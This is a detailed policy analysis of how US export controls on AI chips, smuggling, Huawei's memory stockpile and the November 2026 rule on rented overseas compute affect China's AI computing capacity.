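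Trade statistics suggest that the flow has grown. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. For 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the value visible in public trade data at about $11 billion or more. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but units on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is much more typical of AI servers.

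Nanos and his co-authors also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The largest AI supercomputer in Pilz and Sanders's data, xAI's Colossus, used about 1.5 kilowatts for each of its 200,000 chips. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run a million H100s, and newer chips would supply more compute for the same power. A million H100s is well above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and the 1.5-gigawatt figure covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's estimate does.

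### What a new restriction could reach

A new ban on legal sales would have little immediate effect, because few chips arrive legally. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. They are equivalent to about 40,000 H100e, less than 1 percent of IFP's total. The market research firm TrendForce, in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), expected Chinese products to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. A ban would mainly prevent larger sales later. The chips China bought in earlier years would keep running.

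Another ban would not by itself reduce chip smuggling, which is already illegal. Enforcement can reduce new arrivals, and it can work quickly when manufacturers stop shipping to the countries that smugglers use. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that servers they had already ordered will not arrive. These measures don't remove chips already in China, although the owners of those chips cannot expect Nvidia to service them.

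American rules cannot stop Huawei from selling chips in China, but bans on memory and chipmaking tools can limit how many it makes. These bans do not remove the existing domestic chips, which are equivalent to 904,000 H100s.

Only a rule on rented compute can take away chips that Chinese companies are using now. Rentals make up 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total and 22 percent of IFP's, so losing all of them would cut China's available compute by that much at once. The same drop would take years if it came only from chips wearing out. The actual cut would depend on whether operators comply with the new American rule on rentals. IFP expects China to add 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 1.8 million from rentals, which would bring rentals to 2.8 million.

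Such a loss would hurt more if Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk says that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents this. A reader objected in the comments that distance should not matter much. That seems right, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. The reader thought that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. If distance is not a serious obstacle, the rented chips may be among the best that Chinese laboratories have for training, since many are newer Nvidia models that the laboratories cannot legally import.

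### How often chips break

ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have failed. This omission would matter a great deal if chips failed quickly, because a ban on new ones would then soon shrink the stock.

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. The company ran 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory, a rate of roughly 9 per hundred chips a year.

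The 9 percent is a rate of interruptions to Meta's training run, not of permanent chip losses. Some faults go away after a restart or a repair, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. But the chips were new and a well-staffed operator maintained them, and 54 days is too short to show how an H100 behaves in its fifth year.

Newer data suggest that memory is a weak point. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer. Memory errors occurred about three times as often on each H100 as on each older A100, but the H100's other critical parts were more reliable. These data do not settle how long chips last, because they too record errors, most of which do not end a chip's life.

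Failures also reduce usable compute before any chips are discarded. When thousands of chips train one model together, a single fault can halt them all, so operators keep spares ready. In October 2026, ServerNews ran a headline about tens of thousands of Nvidia chips kept idle in a Meta supercluster to replace ones that fail. A country short of chips has to either keep such a reserve or accept more interruptions.

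Accounting for failed chips lowers ChinaTalk's total only modestly, because most of the chips are young. If the chips inside China were a year and a half old on average and 9 percent failed permanently each year, about 240,000 H100e of the 1.8 million would be gone. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is several times as large.

### Why old chips stay in service

Far more often, owners retire a chip because a newer one does the same work more cheaply. This is called economic obsolescence, and it happens only if the owner can buy the newer chip.

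When total compute grows quickly, older chips soon supply only a small share of it. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, all the chips running today will supply less than 3 percent of the world's compute in three years, even if none fails. In data from Pilz and colleagues, Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90 percent of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. By July 2024, the H100, two generations later, supplied over half.

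Companies' accounts reflect this expectation. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These periods are estimates of how long a server will be worth having, so they are a poor guide to when it will break. Most of China's AI chips date from 2024 or later, so on a six-year schedule few would be retired before 2030, rather than a sixth each year.

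Cloud companies keep some chips longer than that. Microsoft withdrew one of its main lines of V100 machines from its cloud in September 2025, about eight years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Someone else may still be able to use a chip that a cloud company no longer rents out.

A state that cannot buy replacements has much stronger reasons to keep old chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers has improved by about a third each year, so a five-year-old system uses roughly four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. An American company short of power might replace the old system for that reason alone. But electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year uses about $1,050 of electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour, while Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. An owner with no newer chip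 to install would therefore lose all of the old chip's output by switching it off, in return for a small saving on electricity.

China is also better placed than most countries to power and house these chips. Huawei is drawing on the country's abundant energy to build data centres, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). China also seems to have enough data-centre space. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of capacity there for all uses. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 1.8 million H100s would need under 3 gigawatts.

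Smuggling shows that buyers in China still value old chips. Epoch AI interprets the CNAS estimate to mean that about a third of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 were A100s, which Nvidia had released four years earlier. Buyers who take legal risks to get a four-year-old model are unlikely to scrap the ones they already have.

Repair extends chips' lives further. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled clusters and leaves open how well other engineers can fix them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mostly A100s and H100s, and that one of them could handle up to 500 a month. Using Epoch AI's conversion, estimates from ChinaTalk and CNAS imply nearly 380,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025. If 9 percent of them failed each year, about 2,800 would need repair every month, and six firms of that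 capacity could handle them all. However, such firms cannot fix some faults. High-bandwidth memory, which caused about a third of the GPU faults in Meta's run, is very hard to replace once packaged.

Under a ban, chips are retired more slowly than they fail, because owners repair them and keep them in service for a long time. If no new chips arrived, the stock would take three and a half years to shrink by a tenth if only 3 percent were retired each year, compared with 14 months at 9 percent.

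### From a count to a lag

How fast a shortfall would grow depends on how fast China was adding chips, which a total for one date cannot show. Estimating that growth from a single source is safer than subtracting ChinaTalk's 2.8 million from IFP's 4.6 million, because the two used different methods. China's industry ministry reported that AI compute grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, while IFP's forecast implies growth of about 75 percent a year if its total for 2027 refers to the end of that year. By the shortfall formula, a total ban would leave China a quarter short of its expected compute after three and a half months at the ministry's growth rate, or after about six months at IFP's.

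Nobody could confirm such a shortfall from public counts, because a quarter of 2.8 million H100e is only 700,000, and ChinaTalk's range is 3 million wide. A government would learn more about whether a restriction is working by tracking changes in the flow of chips, using sources such as monthly customs records and cloud companies' customer lists, than by estimating the total again.

Most of these counts include some chips that China has acquired but not yet installed. China quite possibly has a backlog of unused chips, which would delay the effect of a ban on new ones, but a backlog as large as the demand-side figures imply is hard to believe. If those figures were right, China would have 2.8 million H100e but need only 558,000 for its work, so it could double the compute it uses every year for more than two years without receiving another chip. Chinese buyers have paid smugglers up to twice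 the normal price and rent about a million H100e abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if so many chips were idle.

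## What happened after the restrictions of 2022 to 2025

The United States tightened its chip controls on China four times between October 2022 and April 2025. Chinese companies kept adding compute each time, and signs of a shortage appeared from a few months to almost two years later. Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the first two rules, Chinese firms had stockpiled a huge amount of memory before the third, and smuggling offset part of the fourth.

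### October 2022: a limit Nvidia could meet by blowing a fuse

The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. It blocked Nvidia's A100 and the new H100. According to government sources cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that exceeded only one of the limits.

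Nvidia had a quicker option because its chips contain small electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture, usually to work around a defect. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800, a similarly limited version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year, together equivalent to 155,000 H100e. In the two years before the rule, they had bought about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to only 62,000 H100e. China therefore legally imported about two and a half times as much Nvidia compute in the first year of the controls as in the two years before them. The A100 figure is the least certain, but even if it were 50 percent too low, China would still have imported more compute in that first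 year.

Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Of the twelve months that the A800 and H800 gained for China, about ten were due to slow rule-making and only two to the time the administration took to notice the problem.

The H800's slower interconnect did make training less efficient. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the compute for the same results, which CSIS interprets as the extra compute needed to train large models on H800s. If so, the rule reduced effective compute as soon as Chinese developers began training on these chips. H100e totals don't reflect that reduction because they count an H800 as a full H100. But the reduction can't have been very large for most buyers, since, according to CSIS,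 there was almost no demand for smuggled A100s and H100s while the modified chips were on sale.

### October 2023: what DeepSeek's models were evidence of

The revised rule of October 2023 banned exports of the A800 and H800 to China, but about 237,000 of them were already there. DeepSeek released its V3 model fourteen months later, in December 2024, and R1 in January 2025. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Startled investors sold Nvidia shares, and the chipmaker's market value fell by more than $600 billion in a day.

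DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours. All the H800s that Nvidia had sold to China could have done that much computing in a day. CSIS reports that SemiAnalysis credited DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, with at least 10,000 H800s, which could have completed the training run in twelve days. DeepSeek's chip-hour figure covers only the final run, not the experiments before it, which is one reason the company needed far more hardware than V3's training time suggests.

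Some observers doubted that DeepSeek had used only H800s, since disclosing any H100s would have meant admitting that it had banned chips. SemiAnalysis believed it also had at least 10,000 H100s. The best evidence for the company's account is the design of its models. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with a slow interconnect, and engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop them.

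Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that they had backfired by pushing Chinese companies to innovate. CSIS disagreed, pointing out that High-Flyer was already obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls. It attributed much of DeepSeek's success to the "lagging impact" of the badly designed 2022 rule. In its view, DeepSeek was still benefiting from chips it had bought legally, and the stricter 2023 rule had not yet had time to work.

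DeepSeek-V3 shows that the 2022 rule failed to keep good training chips out of China, and CSIS agrees. It is poor evidence about the 2023 rule, because the chips used to train it arrived before that rule. The delay alone also doesn't show that the 2023 rule would work later. Training V3 took so little compute that no ban on new chips could have prevented it, in 2024 or since, as long as the old H800s kept running.

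A ban on new chips starts to matter when competitive models need more compute than the old chips can supply. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a run two years after V3 would need 25 times as much as V3 did and would occupy 10,000 H800s for more than nine months. Better algorithms can shorten that run, but they can shorten competitors' runs too.

Claims that an export control needs more time to work should specify how much. By July 2024, nine months after the revised rule, Liang was already saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." When R1 became popular in early 2025, DeepSeek's service had widespread outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. Even if CSIS is right, the outages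 are weak evidence about the effect of export controls, because OpenAI, which could buy any chip, also limited use of its GPT-4.5 model at about that time because it had too few GPUs.

DeepSeek's next project, the R2 model, is better evidence. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia hardware. Chinese chips were available, but they did not yet replace the chips Washington had banned for large-scale training.

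### The H20 years

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, along with 32,500 of AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308X. Together these purchases come to about 245,000 H100e over eighteen months, or 163,000 a year, slightly more than the 155,000 from the year when China bought the A800 and H800. The revised rule therefore stopped China's legal imports of processing power from growing, but it did not reduce them.

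By a rough calculation, Chinese purchases would have come to about 760,000 H100e in those eighteen months if they had kept growing 2.5-fold a year from October 2022, like AI chip sales worldwide. Actual purchases were a third of that, or about half if we include smuggled chips, which ChinaTalk put at about 140,000 H100e in 2024. By the shortfall formula, losing half of its new supply would have left China with a quarter less foreign-made training compute than it would otherwise have had about nine months after the rule, in mid-2024. This leaves out Huawei's chips and compute rented abroad, both of which were growing, so the shortfall in all training compute was smaller and came later.

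For running models, however, the H20s' fast memory meant they could match up to about 1.8 million H100s, more than twice what the trend would have supplied. A government worried about a rival's ability to run a stolen model would have gained nothing from the 2023 rule while the H20 was on sale.

Smuggling grew quickly once the good chips could no longer be bought legally. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources said big operations were moving H100s by early 2024. That summer, journalists at the news site The Information interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Buyers do not take such risks for chips they can easily replace, so the smuggling is an early sign of shortage. It appeared within about half a year.

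### A ban, a reversal and few deliveries

In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20. It granted export licences that summer, as TrendForce notes, but the loss of supply continued after the ban ended. Large orders never came, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, a company that summarises earnings calls. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives total revenue for the same quarter as $57 billion. Nvidia attributed the lack of orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

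Smugglers replaced some of this supply. ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of 312,000 H100e smuggled into China in 2025, more than double its estimate for 2024. Single events can change the result substantially. The 2025 estimate was 240,000 until news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. By either estimate, smuggled chips added more processing power in 2025 than all the H20s ever sold. But they probably added only about a quarter as much capacity for running models as a year of H20 sales, because running models depends heavily on memory, which was the H20's strength.

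The government went further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far better training chip. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Deliveries then took most of a year to begin in any number:

- In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as reported by Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.
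- In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The H200 still brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin, in *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026).
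- In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation. In November it said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because it would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Beijing wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong lacks the power to run the chips still there, according to Tom's Hardware in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

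The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales to China that quarter would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia sold China between 80,000 and 96,000 chips. Even with the small sales of earlier months included, most of the chips in Hong Kong must be ones that Nvidia has not yet recorded as sold, unless the two sources overestimated the number. Either way, China is a minor customer for now, accounting for about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter.

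If the count is right, though, the chips in Hong Kong could delay the effect of the next ban. US export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a new ban would probably come too late to stop chips that are already there. Beijing could admit them at any time. They would add 600,000 H100e, more than ChinaTalk's figure for all the foreign AI chips that China had bought legally until then. At the growth rate implied by IFP's forecast, they would make up for about two and a half months of a total ban.

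Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to another product that the rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's report on the chips in Hong Kong. Like the H20, the card is less powerful than the H200, but the size of the order suggests that Nvidia has again found something useful to sell below the limit.

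### December 2024: how long the memory lasted

The memory rule gives the clearest measure of a delay, because Epoch AI has estimated both the stockpile and the rate at which Huawei used it. By the time the rule took effect around the start of 2025, Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025. At that rate the stockpile would last 15 to 30 months, running out between spring 2026 and mid-2027.

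The range is so wide because Huawei's chips need different amounts of memory. Epoch AI's detailed model starts from 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. It also assumes that a fifth of the chips fail during packaging and take their memory with them. On average, then, each working Ascend 910B uses up five stacks and each 910C uses up ten. From late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the 910B and 610,000 of the 910C, which together used

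300,000 × 5 + 610,000 × 10 = 7.6 million stacks

That left 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had kept making 800,000 chips a year, all of them 910Cs, it would have run out of memory in early May, 16 months after the rule took effect. Epoch AI thinks that HBM smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which would move the date to mid-July.

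These dates depend on a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If Chinese firms had bought 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, Huawei would have had enough left for only 40,000 chips at the start of 2026, and the stockpile would have lasted barely a year. In these cases, the delay is between 12 and 19 months.

Huawei ran short of memory, but its output did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. About half of these chips will have no HBM.

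| Chip | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI's median) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The rule reduced the quality of chips before it reduced their number. Its first visible result, the 950PR, went into mass production in the first quarter of 2026, 12 to 15 months after the rule took effect, and has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei markets it for the stage of inference in which a model processes a prompt, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answer.

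The 910Cs made with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide as much computing power as about 330,000 H100s, more than a third of Huawei's output for 2026. Once that memory runs out, Huawei will have to replace them with chips that use Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or no HBM.

Nobody outside China has confirmed that the stockpile is exhausted. Epoch AI's model has it running out in 2026, but that date depends on an assumption about how Huawei would use what it had left. There are signs of scarcity, however. In September 2026, about 21 months after the rule, Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for the 950DT, up 20 to 50 percent in two months. Cambricon and smaller Chinese chip designers raised their prices too, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). By November, Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM, according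 to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026).

These signs concern newer memory, however, and the stockpile is largely HBM2E, an older type whose stacks are too small and too slow for the 950DT. Huawei could badly need newer memory and still have some of the old stacks left. Memory has also become scarce and expensive everywhere this year. Even Nvidia, the world's largest buyer of HBM, plans to put less of it in its next flagship chip, so part of the price rise would have happened without the rule.

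Huawei is still shipping HBM, but its source is unclear. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, notes that the company names no supplier and that no Chinese firm yet makes HBM in volume. The most likely explanation is that Huawei has used up most of the old stockpile and now depends on smuggling and early Chinese production, but its shipments would look about the same if a large part of the stockpile remained.

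### What made the delays longer

| Restriction | Already bought | Main substitutes | First sign of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, A100 and H100 | About 198,000 A100s | A800 and H800 | None in the first 12 months |
| October 2023, A800 and H800 | About 237,000 of these chips | H20, smuggled H100s | Large-scale smuggling, within about 6 months |
| December 2024, HBM | 10 to 13 million stacks | Slower memory, smuggled HBM | An Ascend chip without HBM, after 12 to 15 months |
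| April 2025, H20 | About 1.5 million H20s | Smuggled chips, Huawei's chips | More smuggling, within about 8 months |

The last column gives the time until buyers or manufacturers visibly changed their behavior, which would come before a measurable loss of compute. None of the four restrictions made China's total stock of AI chips smaller than before.

Redesigned chips caused the longest delays. Chinese customers could legally buy a useful Nvidia chip for most of the thirty months between the first rule and April 2025, with a gap before the H20 arrived. A government can prevent much of this by limiting the chip features that matter for the buyer's intended use. The first rule allowed fast processors with a slow interconnect, and the second allowed slow processors with fast memory. A rule meant to stop a rival from running a stolen model would have to limit memory bandwidth in both graphics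 cards and data-centre chips.

Advance buying added a year or more to the delay in the memory case, where five months passed between the first reports of a ban and the rule. It matters less for finished chips, since a company that buys chips early usually installs them and has more compute sooner. Stockpiled components are made into new chips later, when the ban should already be reducing output. A government that acted without warning after a theft would give its rival less time to stock up, but it could do nothing about what the rival already had, such as the H200s in Hong Kong.

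The United States allowed sales of the H20 again and then the H200, but China has so far gained very little compute from either reversal because Beijing was reluctant to admit the chips. The United States does not control that reluctance and could not count on it next time. If the Chinese government had let ten companies import their full allowances of 100,000 H200s each, China would have gained a million H100e, enough to undo several years of restrictions on legal sales.

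### The missing comparison

Past cases have the same weakness as the shortfall formula, since nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without the controls. CSIS asks how much further along China might be without them, and thinks it could even have overtaken the United States. Before the controls, leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as their American competitors, but China's legal purchases of H800s came to less than 60 percent of the 200,000 H100s in a single American cluster, xAI's Colossus. This suggests that the controls reduced China's computing power, but Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway, for lack of money or customers.

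Counting only China's losses also understates the effect on the gap in compute between the two countries. Nvidia has sold every advanced chip it could get made since 2022, so the chips it did not sell to China went to other buyers, most of them American. A restriction can therefore widen the American lead by up to twice the compute it denies to China.

Chip prices alone are a poor measure of the controls' effect, although they do rise when buyers want more chips than they can get. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. But the price rose while the US was loosening its rules, and growing demand for AI and more expensive memory would have pushed it up even without export controls. A better measure would be the difference between prices in China and in a country that can buy freely, tracked monthly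 from before each rule took effect.

The four restrictions also overlap. The memory rule and the H20 ban came less than four months apart, so a Chinese company that was short of chips in 2026 might have been affected by either or both. Beijing's import limits make the causes even harder to separate. The H200s in Hong Kong are missing from China's deployed compute because the Chinese government kept them out, but American controls may have contributed to that decision. Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, and it might have cared much less about that if Washington had never restricted the chips.

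## Cutting off computing rented abroad

A rule on rented computing can act faster than other chip controls because the chips are in data centres in Malaysia and other countries, and the data centres' operators can end a customer's access within hours. Rentals make up 22 percent of China's computing power by IFP's figures and 36 percent by ChinaTalk's. At the growth rate IFP expected, a total ban on new chips would take about five months to cause a 22 percent shortfall and nearly ten months to cause a 36 percent one. IFP also expected rentals to grow faster than China's other sources of computing power. By interpolation, they would make up about a quarter of the total in mid-February 2027, the new American rule's deadline for existing providers. The table shows how large China's shortfall would then be if nothing replaced the lost chips.

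| Share of rented compute lost | Shortfall on IFP's figures | Shortfall on ChinaTalk's figures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 36% |
| Half | 13% | 18% |
| A quarter | 6% | 9% |

Even if China lost all the computing it rents abroad, its total would return to its level before the cutoff by about autumn 2027 if its other sources grew as IFP expected. The total would still be well below what it would have been with rentals, which IFP expected to supply nearly a third of China's compute by the end of that year.

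### What the November 2026 rule requires

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally import. BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Wang reported on 31 August 2026, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, that restrictions might soon extend to remote use.

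Chinese companies therefore had at least eleven weeks' warning. A warning like that let them stockpile memory chips, but they couldn't store rented computing time. At most, they could bring their training runs forward.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain data centres abroad. It applies when the sender knows that a data centre will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure BIS already used for single chips. An H100 is rated at 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen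 wohl später*, gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

A data centre just under the limit could still do useful work. With 758 H100s, a company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in five months, or hold 58 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. But the limit is far too low to preserve most of what China rents. To rent a million H100e without exceeding it at any site, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading one cluster over several buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network.

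Morrison Foerster adds that the rule applies when an operator changes its customers. An operator that bought chips for Japanese clients needs a licence to rent them later to a Chinese company above the limit, even if it had no part in the original export. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. BIS also made it harder for foreign chip factories and packaging firms to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls,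 if the designer is based in a country to which exports of such chips need a licence. Shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period under certain conditions.

The rule covers only chips on the main control list. H20s fall just below that list's limits, so a foreign data centre could probably rent out any number of them without a licence. That would help Chinese companies run models but do little to help train them.

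### What the threat can and cannot compel

Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions."

This threat is indirect because export law mainly governs the movement of goods. An operator in Malaysia that keeps serving a Chinese customer with chips it received last year is not shipping anything. BIS can't switch those chips off, but it can stop the operator from getting more.

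Losing access to new chips is a severe penalty for an operator that wants to grow. The world's AI compute has been growing more than threefold a year, so a company stuck with its 2026 chips would soon be a very small supplier. The threat matters much less to an operator that built a data centre for one Chinese client and plans no further purchases, because it could go on renting out the same chips for years. The large, well-known operators will therefore probably leave the Chinese market first, and the rest will be those that care least about American approval.

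Some operators may also worry about the legal status of their earlier deployments for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements on this "significant but contestable." If courts accepted BIS's view, the government might have more power over chips delivered before November than it gets from threatening future restrictions.

The best reason to expect operators to comply is that they can find other customers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, links to a story about Asian data centres approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. AI chips are scarce worldwide, so an operator that drops a Chinese customer probably won't have idle chips for long.

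### What has happened and what companies predict

In early December 2026, the rule was just over two weeks old, and existing providers still had more than ten weeks to obtain licences. The first evidence of its effects, most of it predictions, comes from the Reuters report and an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

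| Company | What has happened | What it or its sources predict | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later | Two anonymous people on the missed date, one of them on the forecast |
| Moonshot | It has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models | Twelve months or more between major releases instead of six, if it loses all overseas access | Anonymous people familiar with the matter |
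| Tencent | No reported delay | Later training of its next models | Its president, on an earnings call |
| Alibaba | It released its flagship Qwen4-Max in the week of the rule | Possible effects on some data-centre expansion abroad | The company, with its quarterly results |

Z.AI's missed release is the only actual delay in the table, and the rule can hardly have caused it, because a model due in November would have needed most of its training before the rule took effect on the 19th. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. The source also said that Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile the company released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter of the roughly 3 trillion weights planned for GLM-5.5.

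Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete cut-off, which the rule may not achieve. If each major model takes the same amount of compute, doubling the time between releases means losing half the compute available for training. Rentals make up much less than half of the national total, but Moonshot may depend on them more than most companies do. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

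The dates in the forecast are harder to explain. Cornelißen writes that a longer interval would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. If that means twelve months after K3, then K4 was originally due around the turn of the year, and losing access at the February deadline could not have delayed it. Either K4 was already running late for other reasons or Moonshot expects to lose its rented chips sooner than the rule requires. Operators might well cut off Chinese customers early if they have American ones waiting.

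Tencent's warning is the most direct, because its president, Martin Lau, gave it publicly under his own name. He said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models. But he did not say how long the delay would be, and he was speaking the day before the rule took effect. Alibaba did not predict any delay to its models and said it was still assessing the consequences.

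*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) adds DeepSeek to the companies whose flagship models are stalling, but it is a second-hand account of the Reuters story and weaker evidence than Lau's statement. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind competitors, which is also a prediction, not a measured effect.

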